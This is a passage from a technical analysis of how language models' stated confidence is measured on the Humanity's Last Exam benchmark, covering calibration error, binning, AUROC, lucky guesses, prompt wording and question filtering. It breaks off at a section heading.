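With β = 100, HLE's 2,500 questions make 25 bins. About 14% of the questions have images, so a model that only reads text answers about 2,150. These make 21 bins, and the last holds about 150 answers because of the merging in step 3.

Nguyen and O'Connor used a β of 5,000, fifty times larger, because they had far more data, with over 33,000 predictions for each tag in their tests on single-word tags. The same setting on HLE would put all the answers in one bin, and the RMS error would equal the overconfidence gap. Unlike Phan and colleagues, Nguyen and O'Connor also estimated the uncertainty of each calibration error, by repeatedly drawing new accuracies for every bin from a normal distribution and recomputing the error.

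The original algorithm includes every bin in the sum. The published descriptions of HLE's scoring don't specify whether its code does the same, and some of Scale's published figures give reason to doubt that it does.

### Published errors that are too small

The RMS error can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap if both come from the same answers. Most published results can't be checked against this rule because they include accuracy and calibration error but not mean confidence. Han and colleagues published all three for four models. They also calculated a random baseline for each model by replacing its confidences with random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 100.

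The random confidences average 50%, have a variance of 833 and are unrelated to accuracy, so the baseline's squared error should be (50 − A)² + 833, where A is the accuracy in percent. For o1 that is 42² + 833 = 2,597, and its square root, about 51, is the expected baseline. The gap and the expected baseline in the table below are calculated from Han and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap | Published error | Expected random baseline | Published random baseline |
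|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 51 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 43 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 41 | 36 |

For o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, the published error is about two points smaller than the gap, which is more than rounding can explain. For all four random baselines, the published error is four to six points too small. The choice of bins can't explain this, because the RMS error is never smaller than the gap when the bins cover all the answers. The judge records a missing confidence score as 100, but that can't explain it either if the mean confidence and the error are both computed from the recorded scores.

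One possible explanation is that the code leaves out the last bin, which contains the answers with the highest confidence, perhaps because a loop stops one step early. If o1's gap was about the same in every bin, leaving out 100 of its 2,500 answers would reduce the error from 85.0 to 85.0 × √0.96 = 83.3, and the published figure is 83. For o3-mini, the last bin holds about 150 of 2,150 answers, and leaving it out would reduce the error from 82.6 to 79.7, against a published 80. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 57.7, against a published 57.

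This fits well, but not completely. Leaving out the last bin would reduce the random baselines to about 48 for o1, 41 for o3-mini, 40 for o4-mini and 38 for o3. That puts o3-mini and o4-mini within a point of the published figures, but o1 is still three points too high and o3 is two points too high. Chance variation in the random numbers changes the baselines by only about half a point.

Missing replies are another possibility. If o1 sometimes returned nothing, for example because it ran out of tokens, the evaluators might have counted those questions as wrong in the accuracy but left them out of the calibration error. o1's accuracy on the questions it did answer would then be higher than 8%, and the true gap smaller than 85. A fifth of o1's replies would have to be missing to reduce the gap to 83, and almost half to bring its random baseline down to 45. Missing replies are therefore unlikely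 to be the only explanation, but a smaller number of them combined with a missing bin could account for the figures.

The figures for o3 have another problem. Its published error of 34 matches its gap, allowing for rounding, which should happen only if the gap is nearly the same in every bin. But Han and colleagues describe its confidences as almost uniformly distributed and see no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. With evenly spread confidences and flat accuracy, the error would be well above 40, and leaving out one bin would lower it by only about three points. Either o3's accuracy rose with its confidence more than the diagram suggested, or something else in the calculation reduced the error. Han and colleagues don't discuss any of these mismatches.

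For o1 and o3-mini, the mismatch is two or three points out of more than 80, and it makes the models look slightly better calibrated than they were. If a missing bin is the cause, the effect would be larger on small sets of questions. With 1,000 answers, leaving out the last bin would drop a tenth of the total, and a model with a constant gap of 80 points would get an error of 76. Evaluators who use the code on a single subject, or on a corrected subset of HLE, could understate calibration error by several points without noticing.

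## Can a model's confidence pick out its few right answers?

A model can be far too confident overall and still state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The degree to which it does this is called discrimination. When accuracy is near zero, calibration error shows little about discrimination, because it mostly reflects how high the model's stated confidence is. If a model with 8% accuracy discriminates well, a user can keep its highest-confidence answers and discard the rest, even if every percentage is far too high.

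### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To compute it, the evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0 if the wrong one does, and ½ if they tie, as in the formula in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026). AUROC is the average score over all pairs. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination, 0.5 means none, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

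Suppose a model answers six questions and gets two right. It states 90% and 70% confidence for the right answers, and 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% for the wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in five of them, the wrong answer does in two, and one pair is a tie. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 5.5 / 8, or about 0.69.

The model's mean confidence is 73% and its accuracy is 33%, so its overconfidence gap is 40 points. If it halved every confidence rating, the gap would shrink to 3 points, but the AUROC would still be 0.69 because the answers would stay in the same order of confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AUROC as purely about ranking for this reason.

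AUROC also doesn't depend on accuracy in the way that ECE does. Suppose the same model gives 40 wrong answers instead of four, with the same mix of confidence percentages. Its accuracy falls to 5% and its overconfidence gap grows to 66 points, but its AUROC is still 0.69. AUROC would change if harder questions also changed the model's confidence percentages, but lower accuracy alone doesn't change it.

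However, AUROC ignores the level of confidence. A model that states 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but would badly mislead anyone who took its percentages literally.

### Few right answers make AUROC imprecise

Low accuracy makes AUROC hard to estimate, because the whole comparison rests on a handful of right answers. Hanley and McNeil, whose 1982 paper *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites for the measure, gave an approximate formula for its standard error. With U for the true AUROC, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones, it is:

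SE² = [U(1 − U) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − U²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − U²)] / (R × W)

Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as U / (2 − U) and 2U² / (1 + U).

When wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the standard error depends almost entirely on R, the number of right answers. At a true AUROC of 0.7, it is roughly 0.29 / √R. The table gives standard errors from the full formula for several models' results on HLE and for a small subset of questions. The accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro comes from *HLE-Verified*.

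| Case | Accuracy (%) | Right answers | Standard error if the true AUROC is 0.7 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of 68 questions | 2.9 | 2 | 0.21 | ±0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 67 | 0.036 | ±0.07 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 200 | 0.021 | ±0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 632 | 0.013 | ±0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 1,010 | 0.011 | ±0.02 |

With two right answers in 68, a test can't distinguish good discrimination from none. HLE covers over a hundred subjects, so the average subject has fewer than 25 questions, too few to estimate a single-subject AUROC for a model like GPT-4o. The full benchmark is also too small to estimate GPT-4o's AUROC to within ±0.05, which would take about 130 right answers, or about 4,900 questions at 2.7% accuracy. HLE can therefore measure GPT-4o's overconfidence to within about a percentage point, but its discrimination only roughly.

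Some evaluators set a minimum number of right and wrong answers for reporting AUROC. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports it only for models with at least five of each. That's a lenient rule, since the margin of error is still about ±0.26 with five right answers among many wrong ones.

The same problem appears when there are too few wrong answers. GPT-5.5 got every forced-choice question right in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), so its AUROC is undefined.

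### o3 against random numbers

In April 2025, Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on HLE than earlier models. To find out whether o3 was really better at judging its own answers, Han and colleagues calculated the random baselines discussed in the previous section.

With 20.3% accuracy and 55% mean confidence, o3 had an error of 34, compared with 36 when its confidence was random. Han and colleagues concluded that o3 wasn't significantly better than the random baseline. The other three models did much worse than random. For example, o1's error was 83, compared with 45 for random confidence.

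The expected baseline depends only on accuracy. With accuracy A written as a fraction, the earlier calculation simplifies to:

(RMS calibration error)² = (½ − A)² + 1/12 = 1/3 − A + A²

The published baselines are four to six points lower than this, so the two-point difference for o3 is not very reliable. Under the formula, the baseline also varies with accuracy, falling from 58 at zero accuracy to 29 when half the answers are right.

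Comparing a model's calibration error with that of random numbers reflects its overall level of confidence, not whether it is more confident in its right answers. Random numbers average 50% and o1 averaged 93%, so at 8% accuracy the random numbers were bound to have a lower error. They would also have a lower error than a model that stated 100% for every right answer and 92% for every wrong one, even though that model separates the two perfectly. At o3's accuracy, a model that always stated 50% would have had an error of 30, lower than that of random numbers, without separating right answers from wrong ones at all.

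o3's reliability diagram is better evidence on discrimination. Its confidences were spread almost evenly, and accuracy showed no strong relation to them. With an even spread, each bin has about 250 answers and error bars of about ±5 points. If o3's accuracy had risen steadily from 10% at the lowest confidences to 30% at the highest, the trend would have been visible, and its AUROC would have been 0.60. So o3's AUROC was probably below 0.6.

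Better discrimination also can't explain much of why o3's published error is lower than its evenly spread confidences imply. The expected error is about 45 if accuracy is flat across confidence levels and about 42 if it rises from 10% to 30%. An AUROC for o3 could have settled the question, since about 500 right answers would have given it a standard error of about 0.014, but Han and colleagues didn't publish one.

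### An AUROC measured on HLE

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested an agent on 500 HLE questions. The agent, which apparently ran on GPT-4.1, could write code and search the web. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 66 points and an AUROC of 0.614.

They don't give the agent's accuracy, but their other results imply it. They trained a calibrator, a small statistical model that predicts success from the token probabilities at each step of the agent's work. Its Brier score was 0.090 and its ECE was only 3 points. When calibration error is tiny and discrimination is weak, the Brier score is close to the uncertainty term A × (1 − A). A score of 0.090 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 10%.

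With about 50 right answers, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.044 and the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.70. The stated confidence probably carried some information, but not much. The marking is also uncertain, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human experts on only 90–95% of a sample from the study. If that rate held on HLE, 25 to 50 answers would have the wrong mark, which is a lot when only about 50 were marked right.

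The calibrator reduced the ECE from 66 points to 3, but its AUROC was 0.644, barely higher than that of the stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained another calibrator on MMLU-Pro, an easier multiple-choice benchmark, and applied it to HLE without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.645, but its ECE was 50 points. The two calibrators ranked answers about equally well, and the 47-point difference in ECE came almost entirely from the first one being fitted to the agent's low success rate on HLE.

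### How calibration error and AUROC separate elsewhere

Other studies from 2026 show the same split on different tasks. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 296 of 554 placement decisions right, while its token probabilities averaged 97%. Rescaling them lowered the average to 53%, almost exactly its accuracy, but hardly changed the AUROC.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of multi-step tasks. In two of the settings tested, stated confidence had almost the same ECE but very different AUROCs. The paper also warns that some calibrators reach a near-zero ECE by flattening the scores.

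| Study | Confidence signal | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, HLE | Stated confidence | 65.6 | 0.614 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Stated confidence | 12.1 | 0.655 |
| Ferdous, darkest photographs | Stated confidence | 65.0 | 0.68 |
| *Confidence Comes from Experience*, one AppWorld setting | Stated confidence | 39.6 | 0.750 |
| *Confidence Comes from Experience*, another AppWorld setting | Stated confidence | 39.7 | 0.583 |
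| *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, before rescaling | Token probability | 44.2 | 0.644 |
| *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, after rescaling | Token probability | 15.7 | 0.623 |
| *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Microsoft-Decision-1 | Probability of chosen answer | 33.1 | 0.811 |

The agent's ECE was more than five times higher on HLE than on SimpleQA, while its AUROC was only 0.04 lower, which is within the sampling error. Ferdous's figure for the darkest photographs is rough, since it rests on 22 right answers and has an interval from 0.54 to 0.80. But it suggests that a model with a 65-point error can still rank its answers better than chance.

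Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, and they found that the model had only moved its answers among a few percentages it used often.

Stated confidence is often poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on easier questions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2024 result from Xiong and colleagues, in which GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.627 and was close to random on challenging tasks. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned open models, and a slightly better one in reasoning models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss.

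*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three hard question sets. Stated confidence added information in only 6 of 18 settings once the analysis accounted for which answers the model had considered and how its reasoning converged.

Some recent models do much better. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in its mathematics answers had an AUROC of 0.79 ± 0.09 when it stated its confidence after solving the problem. *ConfidenceBench* found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of percentages and clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

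*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found large differences between newer models on difficult research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90–100% confidence to almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence range. Across models from six developers, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. That count alone doesn't measure discrimination, which also depends on the confidence given to right answers.

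### Telling easy sets from hard ones

Han and colleagues also ran their four models on GSM8k, the set of simple mathematics problems. Every model stated lower confidence on HLE.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k (%) | Accuracy on HLE (%) | Mean confidence on GSM8k (%) | Mean confidence on HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 | 20.3 | 84 | 55 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 18.1 | 99 | 77 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 13.4 | 100 | 96 |
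| o1 | 96.4 | 8.0 | 100 | 93 |

Han and colleagues took this as a sign that the models weren't completely uncalibrated. But confidence fell by only 4 to 29 points, while accuracy fell by 76 to 88. The size of o3's drop in confidence is also uncertain, because a small change to the prompt raised its confidence on GSM8k by 6 points.

Still, o3 stated lower confidence on HLE than on the school mathematics problems, even though its confidence seemed unrelated to accuracy within HLE. A likely explanation is that it responded to how hard a question looked. Apparent difficulty is enough to tell the two sets apart, but it's much less useful within HLE, where nearly every question looks hard.

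Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about age at death, which become harder as the allowed margin of error shrinks. At the hardest level, models stated 34.2% confidence on average, far below their usual level, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%.

AUROC can be much higher on a mixture of easy and hard questions than on hard questions alone. When Zhang and colleagues pooled their results on seven benchmarks, their calibrator had an AUROC of 0.843. On individual benchmarks, the same type of calibrator scored between 0.617 (on HLE) and 0.788. Some of the pooled score probably came from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

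An overall AUROC can also hide poor results in some subjects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 on 1,500 general-knowledge questions, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. HLE has many mathematics and science questions, so a good AUROC on a general test is weak evidence of a good AUROC on HLE.

### Lucky guesses

Some right answers on HLE are luck, and a model's confidence can't predict which of its guesses will be lucky. About 24% of the questions, or 600, are multiple choice. If each had five options, random guessing would get 120 right on average, which alone would give an accuracy of 4.8% on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o got only 67 questions right, so luck could account for many of them.

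Lucky answers pull AUROC towards 0.5. If a share L of the right answers are lucky and have the same spread of confidence as the wrong answers, then:

Measured AUROC = L × 0.5 + (1 − L) × AUROC of the other right answers

If half the right answers are lucky, a model that ranks the other half with an AUROC of 0.9 has a measured AUROC of 0.7. Perfect ranking of the other half would raise it only to 0.75. If half of the right answers in Zhang and colleagues' HLE test were lucky, the measured 0.614 would correspond to about 0.73 for the rest. Nobody knows the real share of lucky answers, and it could be much lower for an agent that can search the web.

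Guessing can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose a model knows none of the answers on HLE. It guesses on the 600 multiple-choice questions with 20% confidence and gets 120 right, and it gives wrong answers to the 1,900 short-answer questions with 0% confidence. Each right answer has higher confidence than 1,900 of the wrong answers and the same confidence as the other 480, so the AUROC is (1,900 + 480 / 2) / 2,380, or about 0.90.

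This model is perfectly calibrated, but none of its answers are worth trusting. Its AUROC comes entirely from distinguishing multiple-choice questions from short-answer ones. Evaluators can remove this effect by computing AUROC separately for each type, although that splits the few right answers into two even smaller groups.

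## How much does stated confidence depend on the way it is asked for?

A model produces its stated confidence the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next after the instruction and its own reply so far. The percentage doesn't have to match any probability inside the model. A different instruction can therefore lead to a different percentage for the same answer, and some of an 80-point calibration error might come from the instruction.

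### Other ways to get a confidence

An evaluator can also read a probability from the model's output. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator looks up the probability it gave that letter. This requires generating about one token (a word or part of a word) per question, but it works only if the developer makes the probabilities available. Michael and colleagues couldn't get them from o3, and DeepSeek's weren't usable.

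Token probabilities also stop being informative when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is nearly certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Token probabilities also suit HLE badly because three quarters of its questions need a short written answer, and a model can write the same answer in many ways.

Even on multiple-choice questions, measured calibration depends on how confidence is defined. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares the raw probability of the chosen letter with that probability divided by the total for all valid letters. Papers report both under the same name. Switching between them changed the ECE by 15 points on average, and in the most extreme case from 89 points to 7.

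A third method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree as the confidence. Müller and colleagues compared this with stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities on science and mathematics questions. Only agreement was well calibrated, but it took a lot of compute because they drew ten replies per prompt and needed follow-up prompts to decide which replies gave the same answer. Han and colleagues estimated that resampling on hard reasoning questions takes 100 times the compute, which they considered prohibitive.

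Agreement between attempts doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten attempts has 100% agreement. Stated confidence is popular on hard benchmarks mostly because it takes almost no extra compute and works with any model.

### A few favourite percentages

When asked for confidence from 0 to 100, six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible whole numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of the items. The most common value was 95 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, and 90 for the Llama 4 models. The clustering is worse in smaller models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.

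Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences from chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Rounding on its own does little harm, because rounding to the nearest 5 moves a number by at most 2.5 points. The problem at low accuracy is that the most common values are near the top of the scale. A model that only gives confidences of 90, 95 or 100 can't be calibrated on an exam where it gets 8% right.

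Wang and colleagues call this habit a confidence prior, meaning the distribution of percentages that a model writes before anyone trains it to be calibrated. They also explain why it is hard to train away. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the percentages it actually writes. If it writes value i with probability π_i, the push on that value is:

push on value i = π_i × (reward for value i − average reward)

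Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right, and the reward is minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The model writes 95% in 999 of every 1,000 replies and 5% in the remaining one. Writing 5% earns about 0.81 more reward on average, but training pushes the model towards it with a strength of only 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.81, or about 0.0008. If the model wrote 5% half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.2, which is about 250 times stronger.

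Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model first on replies whose percentages are spread over the whole scale, then apply reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

Training can change stated confidence a great deal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a right answer at confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The ECE fell from 38 points to 5, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The starting ECE of 38 is probably too low, because the paper also reports an overconfidence gap of 52 points, and the ECE can't be smaller than the gap on the same answers.

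### Rewording the request

Han and colleagues found the clearest effect of wording on a well-known model. They could see no pattern in when o3 stated low confidence on GSM8k, so they also asked it to explain its confidence score. o3 never wrote the explanation, but it stopped giving scores below 50%. Its mean confidence rose from 84% to 90%, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, and its accuracy stayed at about 97%. The calibration errors of the other three models changed by a point at most. The second results table gives o1's accuracy as 93.3%, down from 96.4%, but this is probably a misprint. o1 always stated 100%, so at that accuracy its calibration error would be at least 6.7, not the reported 4.

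Most of o3's improvement came from no longer giving stray low scores, not from the higher average. The squared error is the squared gap plus the variance across bins, so a gap of 12.7 points and an error of 24 before the change imply a spread of about 20 points. Afterwards, the gap was 6.9 and the spread about 6. If only the average had changed, the error would still have been about 21.

o3 was underconfident on GSM8k, so higher confidence helped. On HLE it would hurt. Han and colleagues didn't report results for the new prompt on HLE, where o3's confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale. Suppose the new prompt had again removed everything below 50% and left the rest spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Mean confidence would have been 75% at 20.3% accuracy, and the error would have been √(54.7² + 208), or about 57, compared with the published 34. That is an extreme case, but it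 shows that a prompt that improves calibration on an easy test can make it much worse on a hard one.

Several other studies have varied the request:

- **Tone.** In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues of attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence. An added instruction to make the number reflect the model's internal probabilities had no significant effect. Asking for a confidence at all left accuracy unchanged.
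- **Caution.** *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SteerConf, which shifts the number with a series of prompts from cautious to confident and then combines the results. The paper itself got lower calibration errors by reading an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal activations and steering the written number towards it. Before steering, the two were almost unrelated inside the model.
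- **Numbers or words.** *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been unsure. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.
- **Synonyms.** *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

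The last result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If a new wording added 20 points to every confidence score, the old and new scores would still correlate perfectly, but on a benchmark where accuracy is near zero, the calibration error would rise by about 20 points.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much confidence changes across prompts with the same meaning. For each question, they computed the standard deviation of the confidence, using only the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. They compared ten methods of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, and most gave fairly stable scores by this measure. A benchmark's mean confidence could change even less, because increases on some questions offset decreases on others.

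### The closest test to near-zero accuracy

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right. After each answer, the researchers asked for a probability between 0 and 1. They then repeated the experiment, asking for a percentage instead.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE of token probability (points) | ECE of stated confidence (points) |
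|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 49.7 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9 | 31.5 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 12.5 | 70.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 19.2 | 60.8 |

Adding accuracy to the last column gives mean stated confidences of roughly 85% to 98%, close to o1's 93% on HLE. Llama's token probabilities were nearly calibrated on the same questions, so they gave a reasonable estimate of its chance of being correct, which its stated confidence didn't reflect.

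Stated confidence isn't worse calibrated than token probabilities for every model or test. On Michael and colleagues' mostly easier questions, the stated confidences of GPT-4o and two Llama models were slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that, on their easier benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence was mostly close to or lower than that of token probabilities.

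Asking for confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal changed the results by less than 10 points for four of the five models, and all five remained strongly overconfident. On these questions, the wording mattered much less than the models' tendency to give high numbers. Both requests were neutral, though, and neither included a warning that the questions would be difficult.

### Replies without a number

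Rewording a prompt can also stop a model from stating its confidence in a form the evaluator can read. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded the share of replies from which their software could extract a number. For Mistral-7B, one paraphrase of the prompt reduced that share to 0.2% on one dataset, 0.6% on another and 4.6% on a third. With most other prompts, the share was above 80%, the minimum they set for including a result. An average over all the prompts would have hidden the failure.

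On HLE, the judge records 100% confidence when a reply gives no percentage. Phan and colleagues print the judge's full instructions, which also require it to record the answer as "None" if the reply contains no final answer. A reply that breaks off halfway, or in which the model says it doesn't know and gives no percentage, can therefore count as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

If a share m of the replies lack a number and each is recorded as 100%, the mean confidence rises by m × (100 − C), where C is the mean confidence in the other replies. For a model like o1, with a mean of 93%, even 10% missing numbers would add only 0.7 points. The effect is much larger for a model that states low confidence. Suppose a model gets 8% of 2,500 questions right and states 8% every time, but leaves out the number in 250 replies. Its ECE rises from 0 to about 9 points. Its RMS error, computed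 with HLE's bins of 100 answers, rises to about 28 points because squaring gives the few large errors more weight.

HLE's results tables don't list how many replies lacked a percentage. The number is probably small for leading models, which follow formats well, and the rule for handling such replies hardly matters for models that state over 90% anyway. But the rule will matter more as models become better calibrated.

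Leaving these replies out introduces its own bias. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* excludes them, as do Michael and colleagues, who also dropped 54 cases where a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". These are probably the cases where the models were least confident, so dropping them makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Reporting the share of replies left out, and the error with and without them, would avoid having to choose between including and excluding them.

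### What is the model confident about?

HLE's response format includes a "confidence score" for the answer but doesn't define the event that the score refers to, so the score could reasonably mean several things.

Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's chance of solving a question, estimated before it starts working, from the chance that a particular answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. If a model solves a question in two attempts out of ten, its confidence before reasoning should be 20% every time. After reasoning, its confidence should ideally be high on the two correct attempts and low on the other eight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state both numbers, each with its own target. On a mathematics test, its ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with only one number.

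HLE's prompt has models state their confidence after they have argued for an answer. The model then has more information to judge from, but it may also defend what it wrote. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. If that is right, stated confidence is a better indicator of whether the model would stick to its answer than of whether the answer is true.

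Some prompts define the scale more carefully. The prompt in that paper describes 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. It describes no point between 0 and 70, where nearly all honest ratings on HLE would fall. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten verbal classes with probability ranges, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Five of the ten are below 50%, so the scale presents low confidence as a normal reply.

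Stated confidence can also mean either the chance of being right or the chance of matching the answer key. HLE's judge checks only whether the answer matches the key. If one reference answer in ten were wrong, a model with a 93% chance of being right would have only about an 84% chance of matching the key, and 84% would be the calibrated number. Phan and colleagues also note that some multiple-choice questions are meant to have a *most plausible* option among those given, not a perfect answer. A confidence that refers only to being right accounts for neither problem. But the difference in this example is about nine points, far too small to explain 93% confidence at 8% accuracy.

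### Telling the model that the exam is hard

A student sitting an exam that nearly everyone fails usually knows this and would sensibly lower their confidence. HLE's prompt includes no such warning. Models trained after HLE became well known may recognise its questions and lower their confidence too, but the original eight models could not have done so.

Models may be less overconfident when a question looks hard. In Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death, the models' overconfidence gap was about 25 points when a guess had to be within one year of the true age, compared with 85 points for o1 on HLE at a similar success rate. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ in many ways, but the one-year margin makes it obvious that success is unlikely, whereas an HLE question with a subtle trap might look like an ordinary graduate problem.

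Nobody seems to have published the direct experiment, which would tell a model its own success rate on the benchmark before it answers. The closest studies gave models other rates. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) told models an adviser's accuracy, but not their own, on a set of two-option questions about latitude, and compared their changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

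In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, shifted their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 6% to 51% of the amount that Bayes' rule implies for the stated share. After further training to act as assistants, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The wording of the sentence that stated the share also affected the size of the shift.

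A rough calculation shows what these ratios could mean on HLE. Suppose a model states 93% because it assumes even odds before looking at the question, and someone then tells it that models like it get 8% of these questions right. The log-odds of 93% are 2.59, and moving the starting point from 50% to 8% subtracts 2.44. That leaves 0.15, or a confidence of about 54%.

| Weight on the stated success rate | New confidence |
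|---|---|
| 6% of the Bayesian shift | 92% |
| 51% | 79% |
| 100% | 54% |
| 1.3 times | 36% |
| 3.9 times | 0.1% |

Even after the full Bayesian shift, the model would be 46 points too confident, because it gives its own reasoning too much weight as evidence. A model that overreacts would get a low calibration error simply by assigning a very low confidence to every answer, including the few that were well supported. A lower error after a prompt that states the rate would also be ambiguous, since the model might only have copied that rate.

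### How many points can wording move the error?

Among studies of leading models, the largest change in calibration error from rewording alone is a 15-point drop for o3, at 97% accuracy. At the lowest accuracy tested systematically, 16% to 29%, a second neutral wording changed the calibration error of four of five small models by less than 10 points, from a starting error between 61 and 78. Changing the response format from words to numbers had a much larger effect in one study, but the outcome measured was the number of false claims of certainty, not calibration error.

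When accuracy is near zero, calibration error roughly equals mean stated confidence, so a prompt that changes confidence by 10 points changes the error by about as much. If neutral rewordings change stated confidence by up to 10 points on HLE too, an error of 85 might be anywhere from 75 to 95 with another reasonable prompt. That could easily reverse the ranking of two models whose errors are a few points apart, such as o1 and o3-mini, but both would still be extremely overconfident.

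No published study seems to have reported calibration error under two different confidence prompts on HLE or any other benchmark with accuracy below 10%. Prompts that warn a model about the difficulty could change the error much more than neutral ones. The HLE errors published so far come from one short instruction, and they probably mostly measure the model's tendency to write high percentages whenever it gives an answer.

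## Can selecting questions that models fail make a calibrated model look overconfident?

Yes. On a benchmark made up only of a calibrated model's mistakes, that model fails every question, however confident it was. Researchers use the term adversarial filtering for keeping only the questions that chosen models failed. HLE used a form of it. In principle, this filter could explain much of the overconfidence on HLE, but models are also very overconfident on hard questions that weren't filtered this way.

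### How HLE's builders chose the questions

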